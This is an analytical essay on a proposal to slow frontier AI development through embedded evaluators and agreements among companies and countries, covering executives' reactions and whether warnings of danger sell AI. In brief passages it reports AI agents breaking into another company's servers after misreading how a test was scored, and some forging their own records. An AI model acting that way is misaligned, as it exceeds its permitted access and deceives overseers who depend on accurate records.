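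Anthropic answered part of this a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm that met this standard would avoid Andersen's worst conflict of interest, its reliance on Enron's fees. But evaluators could still be drawn to better-paid jobs at Anthropic, and they would still depend on the company for access.

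The point about legal force is harder to answer. Amodei partly addressed it by asking governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, so Karpf was unfair to describe him as trusting the industry to regulate itself. But a law requiring companies to admit evaluators does not give those evaluators the power to stop a training run, and Amodei described their role as verifying, reporting and assessing. Their main sanction would be publicity, which could matter more once a company's shares trade on an exchange, since a damning report might move the price. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the idea but warns that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

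People also disagree about who should choose the evaluators. Vonk objected that Anthropic decides whom to invite and writes the contract. Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, asked under Amodei's post whether the evaluators would be political operatives. Letting governments choose them would resolve Vonk's objection but add to Sweeney's worry.

### The proposals: agreements among companies and countries

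Amodei's second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would have to allow this, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, and a pact to hold back better models could look like such an agreement, whatever its motive. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, which Vonk took to mean an antitrust waiver. Shared safety standards are probably the easier part, since companies in many industries write technical standards together.

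The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. According to Vonk, the possibilities ranged from a ban on using AI for biological weapons to a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and Amodei considered the strongest version unlikely. He qualified the whole step with "to the extent this is possible" and stressed how hard it would be to verify compliance. Only governments can make such agreements, though Anthropic can lobby for them.

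Amodei said the steps need not come strictly in order, but some could take too long. He feared a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months, and governments rarely change competition law or negotiate an arms-control agreement that quickly. The evaluators could start at once, but their presence alone would not slow development.

For this sort of reason, Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubted that the proposed measures addressed the danger Amodei described. Puel called Anthropic's commitment modest but said it was the first time a laboratory had bound itself to act without waiting for others. OpenAI arguably has a better claim to be first, since its August hold on a large training run caused an actual delay.

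### What speed would count as paced?

Amodei defined pacing as taking "adequate time" to make models safe, with outsiders to confirm this, rather than as a particular speed. The pace therefore depends largely on what the evaluators consider adequate. "Unchecked" progress could mean progress that no outsider has examined, in which case a company with quick evaluators could go as fast as it liked. It could also mean progress without a limit, which somebody would have to set. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing limits.

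His own numbers give a rough idea of the slowdown he needed. If the critical level of capability is the ability to seize the internet, and models would reach it in 6 to 12 months without a slowdown, gaining an extra year or two would stretch this to between 18 and 36 months. Progress would then have to run, on average, at between a fifth and a half of its speed without a slowdown. Amodei did not make this calculation, and a smaller cut would do if the critical level is further away. Progress at half speed might well still seem fast, but a cut to a fifth would be drastic for companies whose investors are paying for growth.

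Any limit would also need a measure, and the obvious ones all have gaps. A cap on the computing power used for training would miss software improvements, which let a company train a better model on the same machines. Claude's speedups in Anthropic's test of training code suggest that this gap could be large. Longer intervals between public releases would not affect models used only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Regulators could instead limit how much AI research AI systems do themselves. This would directly address Amodei's first concern, but AI's share of the research is hard to measure, and counting the code that AI writes would overstate it. Amodei's November sequel did include a speed limit, one of five principles for legislation listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

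### Could anyone check?

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. This is plausible within a single company, because evaluators with badges and laptops can see which training runs are under way, and hiding a large run from them would probably require many employees to cooperate.

Publishing the evidence is harder. Anthropic said in October that it could not share everything relevant to safety, and gave computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. This information would show how fast a company is moving. Anthropic may redact commercially sensitive material from the evaluators' reports, so competitors and the public might see a conclusion without the figures behind it. A rival deciding whether to hold back its own next model would have to trust the evaluators.

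Evaluators also need reliable records. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident forged their own records, so an honest company could still give evaluators a misleading account.

Nobody has proposed a realistic way to place METR staff in Chinese laboratories to carry out checks. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which need a lot of power and specialised chips, but finding one would not show them what its owner is training.

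### Would slowing down cost anything?

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This claim depends on coordination. If every competitor slows by the same amount, they keep their relative positions and none loses customers to a rival with a better model.

A company that keeps its place in the market is still exposed if the whole market grows more slowly while its compute commitments fall due. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) summed up the leading companies' new position as safety over growth, "even at a cost". Amodei's promise about commercial advantage was more reassuring than this summary.

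Venkatesh Rao (2026) was more optimistic still. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, he argued that a slower pace would bring AI sooner in the end, with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The Hugging Face incident lends this some support, since Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause some of its own training. But one interruption does not show that a year or two of deliberate slowing would make up for the time lost.

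Amodei opened the essay by writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On that timetable, slowing the relevant research by a year or two would also leave many patients without a cure in time. His case for pacing must therefore be that an uncontrolled AI would be worse than the delay, or that developers can slow the riskiest work without holding up medicine. He described Anthropic's approach as a middle way between withholding the technology and building it recklessly.

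The claim about the American lead is the weakest. If only companies in democracies slow down, Chinese developers gain on them each month. The United States can keep its full lead only if China also slows down or someone holds it back. Amodei thought the strongest agreement with China was unlikely. He could defend a more limited claim, that the United States might give up part of its lead and still stay ahead. Whether it would stay ahead depends on how long the lead is and how long alignment takes.

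Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI might develop, replied to the November sequel in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He doubted that researchers were just a year or two from knowing how to align AI far more capable than people, even with AI helping them. He therefore wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown.

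In the sequel, Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, which nobody can reliably estimate. Amodei's plan depends more than Lifland's on alignment being easier, because it includes few other options if two years prove too short and China has not agreed to anything.

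### What if the other companies refuse?

Anthropic had argued in June that slowing down alone would achieve little. Amodei's September essay does not reverse that position, which is probably why he promised access for evaluators but left the slowdown to collective agreement.

Amodei wanted governments to compel reluctant companies to admit evaluators. He also hoped for what he called a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe because customers, staff and officials can see the difference. That competition could persuade companies to admit evaluators, since a company that keeps them out looks as if it has something to hide. It works less well for getting companies to slow down, because a company that refuses gets a better model to sell, and many customers will buy it.

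Competitors may also agree in public and then do less than they promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that OpenAI's first agreements with evaluators in November fell short of what Altman had pledged. Amodei's plan has no penalty for this unless governments impose one. If a major rival kept going at full speed, Anthropic would have to choose between falling behind and keeping up. Its evaluators could report on its safety practices whichever it chose.

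## What did Altman and Musk agree to, and who disagreed?

Sam Altman agreed that frontier models should improve more slowly, and he promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Elon Musk also agreed, in three words, but made no promise. Neither said how much his own company would slow down. Within three days, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump had both publicly opposed a slowdown.

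| Person and company | Position in September | Promise made with it | Listing status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the improvement of frontier models | Lasting access for outside evaluators | Draft S-1 filed, sale planned for autumn |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed | Similar access for evaluators | Draft S-1 filed, no sale in 2026 |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Agreed | None in his post | Listed since June |
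| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Broadly agreed | None in his post | Parent company long listed |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposed a slowdown | None | Long listed |

### Altman's agreement and his promise

Altman was moving in this direction before Amodei published his essay. In late August he told *TIME* that OpenAI had made "some missteps" and was slowing down, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*. In the week of the essay he told staff that the company might slow its most advanced work. On Friday 11 September, the day before the essay came out, he suggested in an interview with *Fortune* that the leading AI companies might be close to announcing a pact (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He would not "pre-announce private discussions" with rivals such as Amodei and Hassabis, but he thought a meeting would happen (Garfinkle,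 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

Altman's reply to Amodei on Saturday was therefore probably not improvised. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote on X, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He also backed employee-level access for independent evaluators and said OpenAI would do something similar, as Gupta (2026) reported in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*. By early afternoon in California, three chief executives had publicly called for a global slowdown, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

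Only the part about evaluators required OpenAI to do anything. It was specific enough for outsiders to check whether OpenAI was complying, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in November AI safety researchers complained that the company's programme fell far short of it. The agreement to pace frontier AI development included no limit, measure or date. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that in October Altman was still taking employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed.

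Altman went further in the *Fortune* interview, but in conditional terms. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports him saying that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would readily defy investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. He said OpenAI had discussed pausing as it reached new levels of capability, but his statements leave the company to judge when a pause is necessary. He also defended its "incredibly complicated" mix of nonprofit and for-profit bodies, saying OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business".

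OpenAI gave up little in the short run by agreeing. As Estrada (2026) noted in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, the company had launched a version of ChatGPT for banks on 10 September, built on its new GPT-6 Astra model. Pacing would still allow OpenAI to sell that product.

### Why OpenAI put off its listing

In the same interview, Altman said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety, and that he was happy to delay. Estrada wrote that this was the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026, and that safety concerns were "contributing" to the decision.

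OpenAI had been heading for a 2027 listing since June, but the stated reason had changed. In June the reason was price, with Altman reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). SpaceX's shares had also jumped after its IPO and then fallen quickly, which the *New York Times* described as a top consideration for OpenAI. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if growth held up, and that the $122 billion it had raised in March let it choose when to list (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) traced the explanations from valuation to readiness to safety and concluded that the delay itself was not news.

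In September, Altman gave up Friar's "or sooner", meaning the option to list in the last three and a half months of 2026. That option was realistic, since Anthropic listed in November on a similar timetable.

Some evidence suggests that Altman meant what he said about safety. The June objection had weakened by mid-September because private investors were offering $1.2 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). He had also made the safety argument before. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now* (Shin, 2023) reports that in June 2023 he said OpenAI would not go public because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike. But he also had a personal reason to keep OpenAI private, as he has said he was "0%" excited about running a public company (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*).

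OpenAI's finances gave him another reason to wait. The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, suggested that the calls for a slowdown could hide growth that was already weakening, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). OpenAI's figures do not support Burry's suggestion. Friar said the company's revenue run rate rose 20% between June and July, and OpenAI later reported an increase of more than 70% for the third quarter.

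OpenAI's losses were the bigger problem. It had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, nearly 24 times Anthropic's $567 million, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI figure comes from a leak and Anthropic's from its prospectus. The quarter had not ended when Altman spoke, but OpenAI's losses had already widened sharply in the second quarter, when Anthropic overtook it on revenue. An autumn listing would have encouraged investors to compare the two companies' accounts.

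OpenAI went to private investors instead, and its terms got worse over the autumn:

- In mid-September, when investors were offering $1.2 trillion, OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

- At the end of September it wanted at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, not counting the new money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026).

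- By late October the valuation was $1.25 trillion, with up to $30 billion coming from investors in the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue. Sources called the round a bridge to an IPO, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*.

- By 1 December OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion and had extended the deadline. It had received about $11 billion by early November. It now planned to list in the first half of 2027.

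Even the reduced valuation was 47% above March's $852 billion. Judging by the funding figures, Altman's claim that OpenAI felt no pressure to list is also plausible. Radar Digital relayed estimates that the company could burn through $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The $122 billion that investors committed in March would cover both years if all of it arrived.

There were both safety and financial reasons to wait in September, so the postponement is weak evidence of what Altman would do if safety required something that hurt OpenAI. Holding back a finished model that customers wanted would be a much better test.

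### Musk's endorsement

"Dario is right," Musk wrote on X the day Amodei's essay came out. Musk did not say in the post whether he agreed with Amodei's three proposed steps or only with his description of the danger. Unlike Altman, who committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators, Musk made no such commitment for xAI or SpaceX in the post.

Musk has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 20%, according to Shontell, who gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25%. Musk has held his view for years, so he had reason to repeat it regardless of any share price.

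But Musk's warnings have not stopped him from building AI. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and launched xAI the same year. On 15 September, three days after endorsing Amodei, he was living in a trailer to oversee "xAI’s biggest expansion yet", according to a headline that ran beside Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The expansion shows that he was not cutting back on the computing capacity needed to train models. It does not prove hypocrisy, since SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic as well as using it for Grok, and extra machines do not show how fast xAI is improving its models.

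Pacing would let Anthropic keep training and selling models, so it would not obviously endanger the company's computing contract with SpaceX, though a full halt might. Musk could therefore support Amodei's version of a slowdown with much less risk to SpaceX than the pause he had endorsed in 2023.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Hassabis wrote on X that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward". This is consistent with his position at Davos in January, when he was open to a pause if others joined. His reply is slightly less supportive than Altman's, because approving of the essay's direction doesn't commit him to each step.

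Google can afford a slowdown better than most of its rivals because it makes most of its money from advertising and does not need each new model to bring in customers to pay its bills. It competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it, so it gains if Claude sells well and also if its own model, Gemini, takes Claude's customers.

Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, took a similar position. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed broader testing by outsiders in an internal memo and warned that companies must take time to make AI safe, according to a *Business Insider* report that Slashdot quoted. On 14 September Microsoft published a 37-page manual on how it develops its models and intends them to behave, and asked the public for comments. Outside testing is the part of Amodei's plan that burdens companies least, and even those who doubted the rest could support it.

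Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July employees' letter, which did not call for an immediate slowdown, so his signature is not evidence that he or Meta wanted one in September. Yann LeCun, who used to lead Meta's AI research but had left by then and did not speak for the company, was openly scornful. He wrote that in 2019 Amodei had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release openly, and that "everyone should make fun of them now".

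The 2019 GPT-2 episode is a fair reason to trust Amodei's forecasts less. GPT-2 could do little more than continue a piece of text, and the predicted disaster did not happen. But his September argument also relied on the Hugging Face incident, which had already happened, so that part of it doesn't depend on his forecasting.

Burry rejected the premise on different grounds, arguing that large language models are not artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, so there was nothing meaningful to slow down. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do so without general intelligence because they were good at hacking and badly supervised.

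Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until Google fired her in 2020, thinks AI companies stoke fear of extinction to avoid discussing harms that already exist, such as autonomous weapons. Garfinkle wondered about this too, while calling the safety fears "deeply valid". A person could share this complaint about what the companies choose to talk about and still want frontier development to slow down.

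### Huang's case for speed

On 15 September Amodei repeated his call at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco. Huang appeared there the same day and told companies to "run as fast as you can". He saw no need for new regulation. He said a company unsure about a product should wait to release it until it knew the product was safe, and stop begging the government to step in.

Huang agrees with Amodei more than his slogan suggests, since a company that follows Huang's advice and holds back an unsafe model is slowing down. They disagree about whether each company can be left to make that decision alone. Amodei thinks competition makes that unreliable. Huang's rule also applies only when a model is released, so it would not have helped in July, when an unreleased model did most of the damage.

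Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train and run AI, so Huang had an obvious interest in fast AI development. If developers improved their models more slowly, they might order fewer chips for training, though they would still need chips to serve existing customers. Huang was arguing against Anthropic while Nvidia was in talks to invest in its share sale. The planned investment does not seem to have softened his opinion, and it suggests that he did not expect Amodei's proposal to ruin Anthropic's business.

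### Trump's refusal

The day before, on 14 September, Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In summit in Los Angeles and put the call on speakerphone. Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would benefit only China. Huang assured him that they would not let a slowdown happen, according to the headline of a *TechCrunch* report linked by Slashdot.

The point about China applies to the United States slowing down alone, which Amodei had not proposed as the final goal. Calling the concern a hoax is harder to defend, because Trump's own officials had made OpenAI delay a model that summer.

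Trump had no AI model to sell, but midterm elections were seven weeks away, and a fall in technology shares could have hurt his party. His opposition mattered more than Huang's because two of Amodei's three steps, the agreements among companies and with China, needed the government's help. The endorsements from Altman, Musk and Hassabis were not enough to secure those agreements.

His position did not rule out every kind of safety agreement. When OpenAI signed up its first outside assessors on 16 November, it said it was meeting commitments made under a "White House Accord". Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI did not mention the promise Altman had made on 12 September.

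## Do warnings of danger help to sell AI companies?

Several critics argued in the autumn of 2026 that warnings about AI also advertise it. An executive who says a product might end civilisation is telling customers and investors how powerful it is, whether or not that is the aim. This argument fits some of Anthropic's behaviour well. But it explains the warnings better than it explains the request to slow down, and there is little evidence that executives give the warnings to sell their products.

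### How the argument works

The argument has four steps:

1. A technology that could threaten humanity must be extremely powerful.

2. A technology that powerful will earn enormous revenue, because it can do almost any work that people pay for.

3. The company that gives the warning looks honest and responsible, so it seems a safer supplier and a better employer than its rivals.

4. Customers therefore buy more of its products, and investors pay more for its shares.

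Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the fullest version of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He reasons that if AI companies are to be the most valuable in history, they must be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He writes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

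The first step is weaker than it looks. A product can be dangerous because it is badly made, not only because it is powerful. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, called the summer's rogue agents "really just bad software" in a newsletter post about the companies' valuations, *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* (2026). The Hugging Face incident supports both readings. OpenAI's agents were skilled enough to break into another company's servers, but according to METR they did so because they had misunderstood how a test would be scored. Such an error might put off even customers who were impressed by the agents' skill.

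The second step holds best for computer security. Claude Mythos Preview is dangerous because it is so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and security teams will pay for that skill. The step holds less well for office work. A firm that wants help with its email cares mostly about reliability, and it will not be much reassured to hear that developers cannot fully control their models.

Investors have more reason than customers to follow the argument, because they are paying for future revenue. Karpf noted that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", meaning the sales it could make if it won every possible customer. That is close to the annual output of the United States. An investor who takes the figure seriously has to believe that AI will soon be able to do a large share of all human work. A warning that AI may soon escape human control encourages the same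 belief.

Amodei has openly stated a strategy much like the third step. In the September essay, he wrote that Anthropic had set out to succeed commercially while building carefully, and to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". A company that competes on safety expects a reputation for safety to bring in business. In their letter in Anthropic's prospectus, the founders also told prospective shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks. Securities law required Anthropic to disclose risks, but nothing required it to present the sale this way.

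This reputation for candour seems to have helped Anthropic recruit. Semafor reported in June that most of the company's fights with the White House, including its resistance to the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous weapons, had strengthened its standing with the engineers it was trying to hire. But such a reputation helps less once competitors say the same thing, and Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. It has also not kept the loyalty of the people most worried about AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported nine days after the listing that the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it.

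The fourth step is hard to reconcile with Amodei's request to slow the improvement that supported Anthropic's valuation. A carmaker might boast that its car is almost too fast for the road, but it would not normally ask for a lower speed limit. The request makes commercial sense if investors do not expect anyone to act on it, or if a limit would hurt rivals more than Anthropic, though the claim about rivals is a separate charge.

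### Who makes the argument

Serazio says that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that it forms part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". He does not accuse anyone of lying, so his argument is hard to refute by pointing to the sincerity of the people who warn. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic and insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt, Serazio replied that real risks and a trillion-dollar share sale can coexist.

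He also points out how little the warnings have changed. His article opens with a frontier model behaving deviously and AI leaders demanding a halt, then reveals that the scene dates from March 2023. Investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. The success of ChatGPT and its competitors explains that investment more simply than the marketing argument does, though the sequence is consistent with both. The 2023 letter also asked for training to stop, and many of its signatories had no AI company to promote.

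Some of Serazio's own research points the other way. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes show AI helping with personal tasks such as organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or composing a eulogy. He says companies advertise this way because AI is deeply unpopular and they must make it feel acceptable in people's lives. If he is right, talk of extinction is a poor way to win over ordinary users, and the marketing argument must apply mainly to investors and perhaps large business customers.

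In the *Sri Lanka Guardian* article *AI's Apparent Danger Is Its Selling Point*, John P. Ruehl takes a view similar to Serazio's. He grants that some of the concern is real but regards the constant repetition of warnings as a marketing tool. He also argues that the warnings help the largest companies consolidate their position.

The Swedish columnist Gullström (2026) was much less charitable. In *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* ("Doomsday is the AI industry's best sales argument"), he wrote that it was no coincidence that Anthropic's researchers warned of human extinction in the same week that the company was preparing a record share sale. He called this a sales pitch and said that the media, himself included, fell for it every time. His evidence is mostly the timing, which is poor evidence here because Coxon set off that week's warnings by resigning and attacking his employer,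 and Hubinger was responding to him.

Gullström's more original point is that the precision of a warning is itself a selling point. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Gullström, who has sat through many investor meetings, recognised the tone and compared the estimate to the target prices that analysts publish for shares. A Swedish financial site had listed the 44 Swedish shares with the most room to rise to their targets, an average of 59%. A year later none had reached its target, and the group had fallen 6% while the market rose 16%.

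The comparison with an analyst's target price is a good reason to distrust numerical forecasts of things nobody can measure, but it is weaker evidence that Hubinger's estimate was a sales pitch. An analyst uses a target price to tell a client to expect a profit. Hubinger gave a loose lower bound, "greater than" 10%, along with an admission that Anthropic had no plan for its hardest safety problem.

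Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, goes further than Serazio or Ruehl and denies the danger altogether. His *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026) argues that rogue technology is not going to kill anyone, and that the real problems are AI's errors, the loss of skills among young people and, above all, the threat to global financial stability when the investment bubble bursts. If he is right about the technology, the warnings are false advertising. But he can only show that with evidence about what AI systems can do, and the commercial motives of AI executives don't provide it.

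### Critics with a different complaint

Several other articles from the same weeks resemble the marketing argument but make a different one. Randall saw a contradiction between Amodei's words and Anthropic's growth and said it was hard to ignore, but he did not say that Amodei was warning people in order to raise the share price. According to figures he took from The Information, Anthropic had agreed to $517 billion of compute commitments, covering 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, in the 11 months to August. That is about eight times its annualised revenue in July, though the payments will be spread over several years.

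Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity conflict with Amodei's call for a slower pace, but less than their size implies. The company needs capacity to serve existing customers as well as to train new models, and Amodei had ruled out a halt to training. He also wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, so many of the contracts probably predate the change. New contracts on the same scale after September would be harder to reconcile with a slower pace.

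Randall also quoted Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, who had told CNBC that he did not think investors would necessarily see the calls for a slowdown as bad news. They would have reason to worry if the companies cancelled their share sales and stopped training models and adding computing power, but "that's not what they're saying". Luria was predicting how investors would react, and made no claim about why executives had spoken. But his remark helps with the main difficulty in the marketing argument. If investors ignore the request to slow down because nobody has promised to do it, they can still take the warning as a sign of how capable the models have become.

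His standard is too strict a test of sincerity, because Amodei never proposed to stop training. A company could slow down considerably and still fail it.

Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says, but does not trust Altman or Musk in the same way. He complains that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf is accusing Amodei of weak resolve, and that accusation would stand even if the warnings had not helped to sell any shares.

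In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) asks whether the warnings are hype to attract investment, then sets the question aside as a waste of time. She observes that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from spending on AI safety too, so they could benefit from fear even if it does not sell chatbots. She also notes that AI shares had just fallen. Like Gebru, she argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, at a time when opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

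Anthropic's publications that month only partly fit her description. Its September threat report, which Randall summarised, covered misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 for fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and weapons development, among other things. These are existing harms involving the company's own product. Randall's list of subjects does not include data centres or classrooms.

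The technology journalist Karl Bode holds a view closer to Lennard's than to Serazio's. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he describes the press's obsession with doomsday as a distraction from a deadlier problem, the collapse of the regulators meant to protect the public. He stresses that Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for "all of four months". That short stay limits how much Coxon could have seen there.

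The economist Dean Baker, by contrast, expected danger to hurt sales. In the National Memo article *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic was rushing to list and that the news about "dysfunctional AI" made it easy to see why. On this account, Anthropic wanted to sell its shares before the bad news put buyers off. Baker and Serazio both see Anthropic as eager to sell, but they disagree about how news of rogue agents affects the share price.

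Baker's account is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay. If Anthropic had hoped to sell shares before investors noticed the danger, it would not have wanted Amodei to ask all developers to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them. Two months later, in *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street* (2026), Baker's first argument against the share price was the cost of computing.

Marcus, who suggested that LLM might one day stand for "Large Liability Modules", also thinks danger lowers a company's value, because whoever operates badly controlled agents may have to pay for the damage the agents cause.

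### What the companies and other researchers answer

Amodei addressed the charge in one clause of his September essay. He wrote that Anthropic had always studied the risks, told the public about them and argued for regulation, "even when this gets us accused of hype", doomerism or seeking rules that favour the company. He added that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". The quiet period gave him a legal reason to say little more before the share sale.

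The one checkable point in Amodei's reply is that his warnings are old. He cited his testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, when Anthropic was a small private company and far from a share listing. This counts against the idea that he invented the danger for the offering. It is weaker evidence against the broader argument that warnings help to sell AI companies, since private companies also have to raise money from investors, and Anthropic has done so repeatedly. Accusations of hype would also matter little to a company if the hype attracted investors.

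Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject this line of inquiry in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people cannot tell from an executive's motives whether AI is dangerous, because the danger could be real or imaginary whether or not warnings are profitable. They say people have to study the technology instead and ask, for example, whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after it becomes more intelligent than people.

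This is logically correct, but it also means that proof of Amodei's complete sincerity would not show that an AI botnet could seize the internet within a year. Motives still matter when people must rely on a company's word because it has not published the evidence, as with Amodei's claim that AI progress had sped up since the summer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that questions about motives can tell people a little about how far to trust the executives.

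Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that researchers with no company to promote, themselves included, were warning about AI more capable than people years before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. They say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they advised Amodei against building ever larger models. People who tried to prevent these companies' work were not advertising it. They do now have a book to sell, but they held these views long before they wrote it.

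Others with little or nothing to gain from AI company shares have given similar warnings. The supplement mentions Geoffrey Hinton, the field's Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited living scientist. It also quotes Lina Khan, who put the chance of AI killing everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent" in 2023, when she headed the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator. Khan's guess carries little technical weight, but it is hard to see it as promotion for the industry.

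Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that AI companies usually play down the danger. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, they say, he left this out and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and the economy. If he had thought that talk of extinction sold his product, he would have had a large audience for it that day. But in the same year he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which weakens the example. He seems to have adjusted his message to his audience, which is consistent with either sincerity or salesmanship.

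### Cheap and costly signals

Economists have a standard way of thinking about statements from people who would benefit from being believed. A signal is cheap if anyone could send it at little cost, and costly if sending it requires giving something up. Suppose a company gains an amount *b* when people believe that it takes danger seriously. A signal separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if

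cost to a sincere company < *b* < cost to an insincere company.

A sincere company then benefits overall from sending the signal, while an insincere one would lose more than it gained. The signal can do less harm to a sincere company because a careless company has more to hide from inspectors, or because a company that truly fears a catastrophe values some delay for its own sake.

In an invented example, a reader starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If both kinds of company would publish a warning, reading one should not change the reader's mind. Now suppose that 40% of sincere companies and 5% of insincere ones would postpone a profitable share sale for the sake of safety. A postponement should raise the reader's estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to about 89%. If the company goes ahead with the sale, the estimate should fall only to about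 39%, because most sincere companies would have gone ahead too.

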